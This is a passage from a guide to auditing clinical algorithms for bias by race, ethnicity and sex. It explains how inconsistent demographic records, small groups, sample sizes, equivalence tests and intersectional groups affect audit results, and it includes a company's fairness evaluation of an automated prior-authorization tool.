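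Old categories can remain in use for decades. The Census Bureau's 2010 surname tables, which researchers use to estimate race when it wasn't recorded, still combine Asians and Pacific Islanders, as the 1977 standard did.

The 2024 revision is in force, but its future is uncertain. In September 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) extended two deadlines and confirmed that the new provisions "continue to be in effect." That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that officials were considering whether to use the new categories at all. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then gave agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit their action plans. Agencies must convert existing data collections by September 28, 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. Hospital datasets are therefore likely to mix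 old and new categories for years, so an auditor needs to know when each site changed its form.

The census may drop its race question. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September, would restrict demographic questions. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the plan would end the race question and will probably face legal challenges. It was still a proposal in mid-November, when Grossi's *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026) described its possible effects on health statistics.

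An audit can compare a hospital's own patients without census data, but census counts help auditors check whether the recorded mix of patients resembles the local population and learn which groups have higher rates of a disease. *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black and 520,000 White Americans in 2023. Researchers must divide each group's deaths by its population to see that the death rate is 21% higher among Black Americans.

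NHS codes don't correspond exactly to either US standard. They have no Hispanic category, so a patient from Colombia might choose "any other White background" or "any other ethnic group". The US minimum categories put Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese patients together as Asian, whereas the NHS gives each its own code and lists Chinese outside its Asian group. The codes also differ from the 2021 census in England and Wales, which had 19 categories, including Arab and Roma. Usefully, the NHS has separate codes for patients who did not state their ethnicity when asked and for those who were not asked.

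### How often clinic records disagree with the census

In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked 2010 to 2021 records from 1,290 US primary care practices to patients' answers in the 2000, 2010 and 2020 censuses and the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The researchers converted both sources to the 1997 categories and counted people who chose several races as multiracial. They had census data on race and ethnicity for 5.86 million patients.

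The clinics had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of these patients. When the researchers grouped patients by their census answers, they found that the clinics lacked this information for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Pacific Islanders, a category that includes Native Hawaiians. A clinic cannot see such differences in its own data, because a patient with a blank entry doesn't appear in any group.

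Both sources had an entry for 4.72 million patients, and the entries disagreed for 8.0% of them. Disagreement was lowest for White, Black and Asian patients and highest for multiracial patients, Pacific Islanders, and American Indians and Alaska Natives. Of the 127,160 patients recorded as multiracial in at least one source, only 640 were recorded as multiracial in both.

The clinics recorded two thirds of the discordant patients as White, compared with only 15% in the census data, so the patients looked less diverse in the clinic records. The study's counts also imply that the clinics recorded about 12,700 patients as Pacific Islanders, but that the census data matched for only about 2,300 of them, or fewer than one in five.

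These differences changed the estimated rates of type 2 diabetes. Among Pacific Islanders, the rate was 13.7% with the clinics' entries and 17.0% with the census entries, a relative increase of 24%. Among White patients, it fell from 12.4% to 11.5%. The gap between the two groups grew from 1.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance, to 5.5 points, which was statistically significant.

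The diabetes rate was above 20% among patients whom both sources listed as Pacific Islanders. It was lower among those listed that way only in the clinic records, which lowered the clinics' figure. Missing entries affected the White rate, because only 7.1% of White patients whose entry was blank had a diabetes diagnosis. Group differences changed for all 50 health outcomes, especially in the smaller groups. The rates describe diagnoses among people who visited these practices, so they don't show how common each disease is in the US population.

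Some of the discordance came from particular practices. Ten practices accounted for 28% of the patients who were Hispanic in the census data but not in the clinic records. Of the patients listed as multiracial in the census but under one race in the clinic records, 86% attended large practices that had no multiracial patients in their records. Those practices probably had forms or software that accepted only one race. Practices with few missing entries were no less likely to have discordant ones, so a high completion rate is not evidence of accuracy.

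### Studies of children and military families

Freed and colleagues surveyed 4,333 parents at the three Michigan health systems. They asked parents to describe their child on a paper form that listed their health system's own menu of options, then compared the answers with the child's medical record. The race entries matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children. After the researchers merged the options into five or six broad groups, 79% to 88% matched.

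They concluded that longer menus create more room for error. This is plausible for exact matches, but after merging, the system with only six options had the lowest match rate. Many of its mismatches were blank or "other" entries. Parents there identified 265 children as Black, and the records matched for 188. Of the remaining 77, staff had listed 38 as "other" and left the field blank for 22.

McAdam and colleagues studied 6,009 people who had joined a COVID-19 study through the US military health system. They compared each person's questionnaire answers with their record in the military's research repository, leaving out people who chose several races. For each group reported on the questionnaire or by a parent, the table shows the share of people whom the official records placed in the same group.

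| Group | Children at three Michigan systems | Military personnel and retirees | Military dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77–96% | 93% | 35% |
| Black | 71–91% | 90% | 55% |
| Hispanic | 33–81% | 80% | 13% |
| Asian (military figures include Pacific Islanders) | 44–79% | 84% | 28% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native (Michigan figures include Pacific Islanders) | 0–32% | 62% | Too few people |

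The low figures for dependants are mainly due to missing data. Their enrolment form has no field for race, and about 64% of them had no entry in the repository. Where the repository listed a dependant as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, the questionnaire answer matched in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the group. The enrolment system may also copy a service member's race into a blank record for a spouse or child, which would make the data look more complete without making them more reliable.

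In Kansas City, Cowden and colleagues surveyed the caregivers of 561 children and found that about three quarters of the hospital's race and ethnicity entries matched the caregivers' answers. The hospital correctly identified 98% of children who were only Black, but just 55% of those who were Black and had another identity, and 33% of White children with another identity. More than a quarter of the children had two or more identities, according to the survey.

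### Why discordance is not always error

People don't always report the same race and ethnicity, even on official forms. Ouyang and colleagues found 5.1% discordance between the 2020 census and American Community Surveys from 2019 to 2022, although the questions were similar. Among 4.84 million people who had taken part in more than one census since 2000, discordance was 7.2%. The researchers therefore chose not to treat the census as the correct answer.

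Some people change how they identify. Hudson and colleagues summarise an analysis of five surveys that questioned the same adults several years apart. About 4% of people who first identified as White or Black later gave a different answer, compared with 12% of Asian people, 20% of Hispanic people and 52% of mixed-race people.

The person who reports race and ethnicity can also differ between data sources. One member of a household completes the census for everyone in it, while a patient may answer alone at a clinic. When 96 teenagers in Kansas City described their own identity, caregivers described 18 of them differently, though often the caregiver's description was only more precise.

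Finally, the answers depend on which questions are asked. After asking about race and Hispanic identity, the Kansas City researchers asked whether families used any other words for the child's heritage or ancestry. Hospital staff had not asked this, so some families who named a second identity in the survey may not have had the chance to do so at registration.

Ouyang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. When they counted a single race in the clinic record as a match if it was one of a multiracial person's races, discordance between the clinics and the census fell from 8.0% to 5.4%, close to the 5.1% they found between the two census sources. One interpretation is that forms and procedures cause about three percentage points of the discordance, and changes in how people identify account for about five. But the researchers acknowledge that discordance between the clinics and the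 census may have largely different causes from discordance between the two census sources, in which case subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

An auditor has to decide which record of race or ethnicity suits the question. Self-reported identity is usually the best choice for finding out which communities an algorithm serves badly. If the concern is that nurses take some patients' symptoms less seriously because of how they look, a clerk's impression of the patient's race could be informative, provided the auditor knows the entry was recorded that way. For a model that uses race as an input, the auditor also needs the entry the model received, because it affected the prediction even if the patient would disagree with it.

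### What wrong entries do to an audit

In this invented example, an algorithm is used to detect a disease that 1,000 patients have, 20 of whom belong to a small ethnic group. It flags 60% of those 20 patients and 80% of the other 980, so the true gap in sensitivity is 20 percentage points.

Staff recorded only half of the small group correctly and listed the other ten as belonging to the majority. They also wrongly placed 1.2% of the other 980 patients, about 12 people, in the small group. The table shows what the auditor would find on average if these mistakes were unrelated to whether the algorithm flagged the patient.

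| Invented example | Ill patients | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, true membership | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Everyone else, true membership | 980 | 784 | 80% |
| Small group, according to the records | 21.8 | 15.4 | 71% |
| Everyone else, according to the records | 978.2 | 780.6 | 80% |

The measured gap is about 9 points, less than half the true gap. The records are right for almost 98% of patients, but the small group is so small that when 1.2% of everyone else is wrongly recorded as belonging to it, those patients make up more than half of its recorded members.

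The size of this effect depends on two proportions. Let *a* be the share of patients recorded in the group who truly belong to it, and *b* the share of patients recorded outside the group who truly belong to it. If the mistakes are unrelated to whether the algorithm flags a patient, then:

measured gap = (*a* − *b*) × true gap

In the example, *a* is 46% and *b* is 1%, so a 20-point gap appears as 0.45 × 20 = 9 points. The clinic records in the study by Ouyang and colleagues could be worse for Pacific Islanders. If the census answers were right, *a* would be about 18% and *b* close to zero, and a 20-point gap would appear as less than 4 points.

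Mistakes related to illness or to the site can instead enlarge or reverse a gap. Suppose ten of the 20 patients attend a hospital with old monitors, where the algorithm flags only three of them, and the other ten attend a hospital with newer equipment, where it flags nine. If the first hospital records the group correctly but the second lists its ten patients as majority, the auditor will find a sensitivity of 30% for the group and a gap of 50 points. If only the second hospital records the group correctly, the auditor will find a sensitivity of 90%, about 10 points higher than for everyone else.

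Illness can have a similar effect within one hospital. Sicker patients tend to visit more often, so staff have more chances to fill in a blank race or ethnicity field, and the algorithm has more data on them. An audit that drops everyone with a missing entry may then test the algorithm mostly on the patients for whom it works best.

### When a model and a clinic classify people differently

A model can be trained on data that classify race one way and then used in a clinic that classifies it another way. Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025) examine this problem in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* without assuming that either classification is the true one. In their notation, a study reports P(y|w), the probability of an outcome *y* for people in the study's category *w*, but a clinician needs P(y|x), the probability for people in the clinic's category *x*. These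 probabilities may differ even if *w* and *x* have the same label, because the label can cover different people in the study and in the clinic.

Suppose a study classifies 1,000 people as White and finds that 200 of them, or 20%, have a disease. The clinic uses a narrower definition and would classify only 900 of them as White. If the other 100 all have the disease, the rate among the 900 is 100 in 900, or 11%. If none of the 100 has it, the rate is 200 in 900, or 22%. We can't tell from the study alone where in this range the true rate lies.

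In general, if the study's rate is *r* and the clinic would reclassify a share *p* of the study's group, the clinic's rate lies between (*r* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) and *r*/(1 − *p*), and within 0 and 1. This assumes that everyone in the clinic's group would also be in the study's group and that the two populations are otherwise alike.

Venkataramani and colleagues tested the change in the US categories with a survey of 955 adults in October 2025. The respondents had answered the older two-part question at least three months earlier, and now answered the new combined one. After the researchers converted the new answers to the old categories, 12% of people's answers still differed from their earlier ones. From the old classification alone, the researchers could tell only that between 9% and 39% of people who were Hispanic under the new one had diabetes. The survey had also asked about diabetes, and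 the actual figure was 13.6%.

The range covers every possibility, including unlikely ones, so the actual error may be much smaller. Narrowing the range requires either data on how the same people answer both questions or an assumption that the two groups have similar rates.

Merging categories is easier than splitting them. If a study reports separate risks for Chinese and Indian patients, a clinic that records only "Asian" can combine them into one figure, as long as it knows the proportion of each group. But if a study counted Middle Eastern patients as White, the clinic cannot get a separate figure for them from that study.

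When a hospital adopts a new form for recording race and ethnicity, a race-aware model may give some patients a different prediction even though their health has not changed. A race-free model's predictions will stay the same, but audits from before and after the change may not be comparable. Venkataramani and colleagues suggest collecting both the old and new classifications for a time so that analysts can link them. A hospital could do this with a sample of its patients.

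### Checks to run before comparing groups

The auditor should first calculate the share of missing entries by site and by year, then by whether patients had the outcome and by whether the algorithm flagged them. "Unknown", "declined" and "other" should each have their own row, since they can have different causes. The auditor should also look for large clinics with no patients in a category, such as multiracial or Hispanic, because their forms may not offer it.

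Next, the auditor should find out where the entries came from by obtaining every version of the registration form and the tables that convert its codes, and by asking front-desk staff what they do when a patient is in a hurry or too ill to answer. If the database records whether each entry came from the patient, the auditor can compare the mix of groups in self-reported entries with the mix in the rest.

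Many patients will have several race or ethnicity entries over time. A few changes spread over the years are normal, but thousands in one month suggest that a software update changed the codes. The auditor should choose which entry to use before seeing any results. A reasonable rule is to group patients by their most recent self-reported entry and, if the model uses race, to keep the entry it received for a separate analysis.

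The last check is to ask a sample of patients directly. In the Michigan study, fewer than 5% of the parents approached declined to take part. The researchers used the hospital's own menu, which prevents a difference in wording from looking like a mistake by staff. The auditor should draw a separate sample from each recorded group, because a simple random sample would contain few people from small groups. With 100 patients from one group, the auditor can estimate the share who confirm their entry to within about 10 percentage points.

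The auditor also needs to sample patients recorded in other groups, to find members of the small group whom the records miss. This sample has to be larger because few of those patients will be members, only about one in 100 in the invented example. If the samples gave the proportions in that example, the auditor could divide the measured gap of 9 points by 0.45 to recover the true gap of 20. That correction is valid only if the recording mistakes are unrelated to whether the algorithm flags a patient, so the auditor should first compare how often it flagged patients with correct entries and patients with wrong ones.

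## Choosing race and ethnicity categories and forming large enough groups

An auditor who is satisfied with the race and ethnicity entries still has to decide which ones to combine. Broad groups can hide differences between the smaller groups within them, but results for small groups are less certain. Suppose an algorithm flags 80% of 600 Asian patients who have a disease. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But the 600 could consist of 400 Chinese patients, of whom the algorithm flags 90%, and 200 Vietnamese patients, of whom it flags 60%. If the auditor split the 600 into ten groups of 60, the margin of error for each would be about 10 points. An algorithm that worked equally well for all ten could then seem, by chance, to work better for some than for others.

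### What broad categories hide

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) studied 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients could describe themselves broadly, as "Asian", or more specifically, as "Asian - Chinese". The paper compared four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) with 26 narrow ones. About 80% of patients gave only a broad answer, and the paper counted them as separate groups among the 26.

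The team tested five risk scores. Two of them, NEWS and CART, already existed and were based on vital signs and age. The team trained the other three to predict hospital admission, a critical outcome (death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours) and a return visit within 72 hours of discharge. They measured AUC, the false positive rate, the share of cases missed, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model finds cases without raising false alarms.

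Every broad group contained at least one narrow group whose results differed significantly from those of the broad group as a whole. For example, the admission model missed more cases among Brazilian patients, whom the study counted as White, than among White patients overall. For the three models the researchers had trained, results varied more within the four broad groups, on average, than between them in 9 of 12 combinations of outcome and measure. In some combinations, the variation within groups was more than twice as large.

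Chance could explain part of this, because results vary more in small groups. Korean patients made only 774 visits, which would include about 23 return visits at the overall rate of 3%. Movva and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests and repeated the broad comparison with samples as small as the narrow groups. The same 9 combinations still showed more spread inside the broad groups.

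Differences in how often each group had the outcome explain more of the pattern. Three of the four measures were correlated with that frequency, so some gaps don't mean the model ranked patients less well. The fourth, AUC, was not correlated with it but also varied within broad groups. The study covers one hospital, so an auditor elsewhere cannot use it to decide which groups to worry about.

Later studies of other tools have found similar differences. *Coarse Race and Ethnicity Labels Mask Granular Underdiagnosis Disparities* (2023) reported them in models that read chest X-rays. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT, a set of race-free equations that estimate ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Using the records of 542,848 adults in Southern California, they divided the average predicted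 risk by the observed rate, so a ratio above 1 means the equation overestimated risk. The table shows results for the basic version of the equation.

| Group (all non-Hispanic) | Adults | Predicted risk divided by observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Asian, all groups together | 110,855 | 1.18 | 1.14 to 1.21 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.24 to 1.56 |
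| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 1.19 to 1.40 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 1.02 to 1.11 |
| Southeast Asian, except Vietnamese | 5,197 | 1.04 | 0.91 to 1.19 |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.95 |

The ratios differ as much within the Asian group as they do between Asian and White adults. The table also shows the danger of combining Asian patients with Pacific Islanders, as many datasets still do. The equation overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders. Because Asian adults outnumbered Pacific Islanders by 14 to one, a combined figure would have made the equation appear to overestimate risk for both groups.

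Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, tested the same equations on 361,778 patients in Northern California. They too found that PREVENT overestimated risk for Chinese patients and was about right for Indian patients, but they found a clear overestimate for Filipino patients, where Au and colleagues found only a small one. The two teams measured calibration differently, so the patients may have differed less than the results suggest. Both teams judged that the equations worked well overall. An auditor could use such findings to decide which groups to separate, but would still need to test them locally.

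### "Other", "Unknown" and people who fit several groups

Researchers can form different groups from the same records. Movva and colleagues followed census guidelines and counted Brazilian and Portuguese patients as White, but noted that some scholars disagree. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* used data from the same emergency department and reduced 33 entries to five groups by taking the first word of each label. That rule would put entries such as "Portuguese" and "South American" in "Other". *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, which also used the hospital's records, compared only White and Black patients. It excluded Brazilian, Hispanic and mixed-race patients as ambiguous, and kept 79.6% of visits.

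"Other" can be a large group of patients with little in common. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) used records from a Boston children's hospital where "Other" was the largest race category, with 38.3% of visits. It included families who declined or were unable to answer and those whose race was unknown. A gap in such a group may be real, but nobody can tell which patients it affects. The ethnicity field may show that some patients in the group are Hispanic.

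**"Unknown"** patients can be sicker or healthier than average, which is another reason to keep them as a separate group. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) found a raised death rate among a small group of patients of unknown race admitted to hospital at Stanford. In primary care, by contrast, Yan and colleagues found that 2.7% of patients in the unknown group developed cardiovascular disease, compared with 6.3% of all patients. PREVENT overestimated risk more for this group than for any other main group. Follow-up averaged 6.6 years for this group and 8.1 years overall, so some of the apparent overestimate may reflect unrecorded illness.

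**Hispanic patients** can be of any race. The Stanford study used a common rule, which counts patients as Hispanic if their recorded ethnicity is Hispanic and otherwise uses their recorded race. This rule puts each patient in one group but removes Black Hispanic patients from the Black group, so it is the wrong choice if the auditor suspects that a sensor works poorly on dark skin. An auditor with enough patients can instead combine ethnicity and race into groups such as "Hispanic, Black" and "Hispanic, White".

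Multiracial patients are often too few to analyse alone. Yan and colleagues put them in "Other" with American Indians and Pacific Islanders. An auditor could instead count a patient who is both Black and White in each of those groups. This keeps multiracial patients out of a mixed category, but the groups then overlap, so the auditor cannot treat them as independent samples. Running the audit both ways shows whether the choice changes the results.

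**White versus non-White** is the crudest split. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) notes that IBM's AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit for fairness tests, divides people this way because many of its methods accept only two groups. Combining groups can cancel out errors in opposite directions. In Northern California, PREVENT overestimated risk for Asian patients and underestimated it for Black patients, and a single non-White group would have averaged the two errors. An auditor who cannot get enough patients any other way can still use the split, but finding no gap would be weak evidence about any one group.

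### How many patients a comparison needs

Before merging groups, an auditor should work out how many patients the comparison needs. This depends on the size of the gap worth finding and on the test's power, which is the chance that it will detect a gap of that size if one exists. For two groups of equal size with sensitivities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of ill patients needed in each group is:

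*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power. Detecting the difference between a sensitivity of 70% in one group and 80% in the other requires 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290, ill patients in each group. If 5% of patients are ill, each group needs about 5,800 patients.

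| Sensitivities | Ill patients needed in each group | All patients in each group, if 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | about 80 | about 1,600 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 | about 5,800 |
| 75% and 80% | about 1,090 | about 21,800 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. False positive rates are easier to compare when a disease is rare, because most patients are healthy.

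A very large comparison group helps only a little when the other group is small. In the invented sepsis example, the smallest racial group has 90 cases a year, and the hospital tests each attribute at the 1.25% level. Even if the hospital compared that group with well over 1,000 White patients a year, it would need almost three years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. The developer might update the alert in that time. Pooling data from several hospitals is quicker, provided they use the same version of the alert and record race in compatible ways.

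Published results are often based on far fewer cases. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* reports results for several ways of filling in missing data. With one of them, sensitivity was highest among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, at 33%, compared with 24% among White patients. But the 33% represents only seven of 21 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 57%, so the model could be much better or much worse for these patients than for White patients.

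### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Suppose an algorithm flags 40 of 50 ill patients in one group and 35 of 50 in another. A standard test finds no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 10 percentage points runs from 7 points in favour of the second group to 27 points in favour of the first. An auditor who reported that the algorithm worked equally well for both groups would be ignoring most of that range. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* found no major drop in performance by sex, race or ethnicity, but warns against taking this as evidence that using the model would be fair.

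To support a claim that two groups have similar results, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a tolerance band, the largest gap too small to matter in practice, and then checks where the confidence interval for the gap falls:

- If the whole interval is inside the band, the results are close enough to count as equivalent.
- If the whole interval is outside the band, there is a gap large enough to matter.
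- If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the result is inconclusive.

Showing that an algorithm's sensitivity is similar in two groups can take more patients than looking for a gap. If the true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, an auditor needs about 1,350 ill patients in each to have an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference fits within 5 points either way. A band of 10 points either way requires about 340 per group. Auditors must choose the band before they see the results, because otherwise they could widen it until the algorithm passes.

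### Anterior's audit of its own tool

Anterior, a health technology company, used this approach to test its own product. The product automates part of prior authorization, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay. It uses language models to compare a patient's records with the insurer's guideline, then recommends either approval or further review by a person, never refusal.

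In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases under 27 guidelines. They counted every disagreement as an error and found 230 wrong approvals and 203 unnecessary referrals for review, an error rate of 6%. They compared error rates between groups instead of approval rates because groups can differ in how often they meet the medical criteria. They set a tolerance band of 5 percentage points either way and required at least 80% power before concluding that there was no meaningful gap.

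| Groups compared | Error rates | 95% confidence interval for the gap, in points | Power to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | 100% |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | 100% |
| Insurance linked to low and high income | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | 88% |
| Non-White and White | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | 51% |

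The team took each patient's race from the clinical documents, but it was missing in 86.9% of cases, leaving 757 White and 164 non-White patients. The interval for race is barely inside the band. The percentages imply about 11 errors among the non-White patients, and with ten, the interval would have crossed the band's lower edge.

The test also had only about an even chance of detecting a 5-point gap. For 80% power, the team would have needed more than 400 non-White patients to compare with the 757 White patients. When the team adjusted for the guideline and one other attribute, all three intervals for race crossed the band. Selvaraj and colleagues judged the result for race inconclusive but found no meaningful gap for the other three attributes.

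More patients would not solve every problem. Patients whose documents mention race may differ from the rest. Their error rate was about 7.2%, compared with 5.9% for everyone else, although that difference could be due to chance. The non-White group also combines patients for whom the tool might work well with others for whom it might not.

All three authors work for Anterior, whose own reviewers supplied the correct answers, and the team chose the five-point band. That band is generous when the overall error rate is 6%, since the tool could make almost twice as many errors in one group as in another and still pass. The error rate also combines two mistakes with different consequences. An unnecessary referral can delay a patient's treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. A group with more unnecessary referrals and fewer wrong approvals could have a normal total, so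 an independent auditor should test the two separately. Still, the authors published enough detail to reveal these weaknesses, and they did not present the result for race as a pass.

### Groups defined by two or more attributes

An algorithm can appear to treat racial groups equally, and men and women equally, while failing people of a particular race and sex. In this invented example, each of the four combinations of race and sex has 100 ill patients.

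| Sensitivity | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Group B | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both groups | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A test by race finds no gap, and neither does a test by sex. Computer scientists call this problem "fairness gerrymandering".

In 2022, researchers at Stanford found a possible case while auditing two models that predict whether a patient will die within a year. Doctors use such predictions to decide which patients to ask about the care they want near the end of life. To avoid waiting a year to count deaths, the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if each patient died in that time. They treated "no" as the outcome the models should predict.

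Among hospitalized cancer patients, a model from the health record company Epic flagged 27% of those whose death would not have surprised their doctor, but only 2 of the 22 who were Hispanic with race recorded as "Other". It flagged two of the nine women in this smaller group and none of the 13 men. Stanford's own model also had low sensitivity for such men in general medicine, though not among cancer patients.

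Thirteen patients are too few to show conclusively that sensitivity is lower in this group. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate a confidence interval, repeatedly resamples the data, but resampling 13 misses always gives a sensitivity of zero. An exact method gives an interval from 0% to about 25%, just below the overall figure of 27%, but the researchers compared many groups, and some patients appeared more than once because they returned to hospital. The doctors may also have overestimated these men's risk. The finding justifies examining more patients, and the researchers sensibly recommend reporting such results as a fraction, here 0 of 13, alongside the percentage.

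The audit took an average of 115 staff hours in each of three clinical settings, spread over eight to ten months. Preparing and analysing the data took 48 hours. Recruiting doctors and running an incentive scheme that offered them chocolates took another 48. The doctors needed about nine hours to give and record their answers. The team estimated that it could repeat the work in 75 hours.

Lett and colleagues used a larger sample, 160,016 emergency visits by adults, to train models that predict hospital admission. Correcting the models for race or ethnicity and for gender separately reduced the average calibration error across intersectional groups from 0.083 to 0.074. Correcting for the combinations reduced it to 0.065. Overall AUC barely changed. The difference is modest, but it shows that correcting for single attributes can leave errors in the combinations.

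### Limiting the number of combinations

Intersectional groups multiply with each added attribute, so six racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 36 combinations. In the sepsis example, the 90 annual cases in the smallest racial group would be split across six of these combinations, an average of 15 each. Comparing every combination with every other would take 630 tests.

The simplest remedy is to choose a few combinations in advance and give a reason for each. For the sepsis alert, older patients who prefer a language other than English would be a good choice, because they may have no fever and their notes may lack usable information about confusion. Combinations that nobody can link to a possible failure can wait for the exploratory analysis.

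A second remedy is partial pooling, which moves each group's result towards the average, and moves small groups furthest:

pooled estimate = *w* × group's own result + (1 − *w*) × overall result

The weight *w* on a group's own result equals *V* / (*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance of the true results between groups and *E* is the variance due to chance in that group's result. Suppose overall sensitivity is 80% and groups' true sensitivities typically differ from it by about 10 points. If the algorithm flags 10 of 20 ill patients in a group, the pooled estimate is about 63%. If it flags 100 of 200, the estimate is about 52%, because the larger sample has less chance variance and its result gets more weight.

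Partial pooling reduces false alarms, but it can also shrink a real gap in a small group. Some versions use results from related groups, such as results for Black men to improve an estimate for Black women. Wang and colleagues suggest this for training models, but only in specific circumstances. Sharing results this way would be misleading in the invented table above, where men and women in the same racial group have very different results. The auditor should therefore publish the original counts beside the pooled estimates.

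Finally, the auditor needs to correct for the number of tests. Lett and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni method, which ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With 36 tests, the smallest must be below 5% divided by 36, the next below 5% divided by 35, and so on until a *p*-value misses its threshold. This controls false alarms just as well as dividing by 36 every time, and detects at least as many real gaps. But the first threshold is so strict that detecting a difference between 70% and 80% sensitivity would take about 600 ill patients per group, roughly twice the usual number. For a group as small as 13, the auditor will learn more by reviewing every missed case.

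## Testing by sex and gender

Most hospitals record almost every patient's sex, and the two main groups are large, so auditing by sex is easier than auditing by race. But the auditor still has to find out what the recorded entry means.

### What the sex field may hold

A sex field may hold a patient's sex at birth, the sex on their legal documents, or their gender identity. Staff also sometimes enter whichever value makes other software work. A laboratory system, for example, uses M or F to choose the normal range for haemoglobin, and an insurer's software may reject a claim for a cervical smear if the patient is recorded as male.

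The table shows how each meaning would classify four invented patients. A trans man is a man whose recorded sex at birth was female, and a trans woman is a woman whose recorded sex at birth was male.

| Invented patient | Sex at birth | Legal sex | Gender identity | Haemoglobin range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, female at birth | Female | Female | Woman | Female |
| Trans man, takes testosterone, has changed his documents | Female | Male | Man | Male |
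| Trans woman, takes no hormones, has not changed her documents | Male | Male | Woman | Male |
| Non-binary person, takes no hormones, has not changed their documents | Female | Female | Non-binary | Female |

Three of the four people belong in the female group by sex at birth. Two belong there by legal sex and two by gender identity, but they are not the same two. The choice of attribute will rarely change the overall results for men and women, because it affects few patients, but it can matter a great deal to those patients. In England, the NHS has sent automatic invitations for cervical screening only to people registered as female, so a trans man registered as male could miss them even if he has a cervix.

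### How often researchers confuse sex with gender

In 2022, Kendra Albert and Maggie Delano described three problems in machine learning research that uses health records. "Sex/gender slippage" is using words for sex to mean gender, or the reverse. "Sex confusion" arises because a single sex variable can have many meanings. "Sex obsession" is assuming that sex at birth is the right variable for most questions.

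In *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 studies published from 2019 to 2022. Ten considered sex, and all ten treated it as either male or female. None of the 17 distinguished sex from gender, and five labelled sex as gender.

Tools in current use have the same problem. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, examined MDCalc, a popular website of medical calculators, in May 2025. Of its 821 tools, 84 had an input for sex or gender, and 16 of those used mismatched terms. Fifteen had a gender field with the options "male" and "female", and one had a sex field with the options "man" and "woman".

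A calculator with a mismatched label may still give correct answers. Even when the label matches, the data behind it may be unclear. Of the 70 original studies that specified sex or gender, 55 took it from health records, where the field could have had any of the meanings above. An auditor therefore needs to check how the developer's data source defined the field, as well as the label on the calculator's screen.

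### Changes to official data since 2025

In January 2025, a US executive order defined sex as an unchangeable biological classification, male or female. It required federal agencies to list only "male" and "female" on forms that ask for sex, and to stop asking about gender identity. Agencies then removed gender identity questions from some national surveys. The order applies to federal agencies, so it does not by itself stop a hospital from recording gender identity.

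In Britain, a government-commissioned review led by the sociologist Alice Sullivan recommended in March 2025 that public bodies record sex by default and ask about gender identity separately. The following month, the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, while gender reassignment remains a separate protected characteristic. The ruling does not specify which fields a medical record should contain.

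Supporters of these changes argue that a field with one fixed meaning makes data comparable over time and helps clinicians offer the right tests. Opponents of the US order reply that researchers cannot find health disparities among transgender people if nobody asks who is transgender. In Britain, critics of the Sullivan review worry that a visible record of birth sex could reveal a patient's history to staff who don't need to know it, and deter some people from seeking care.

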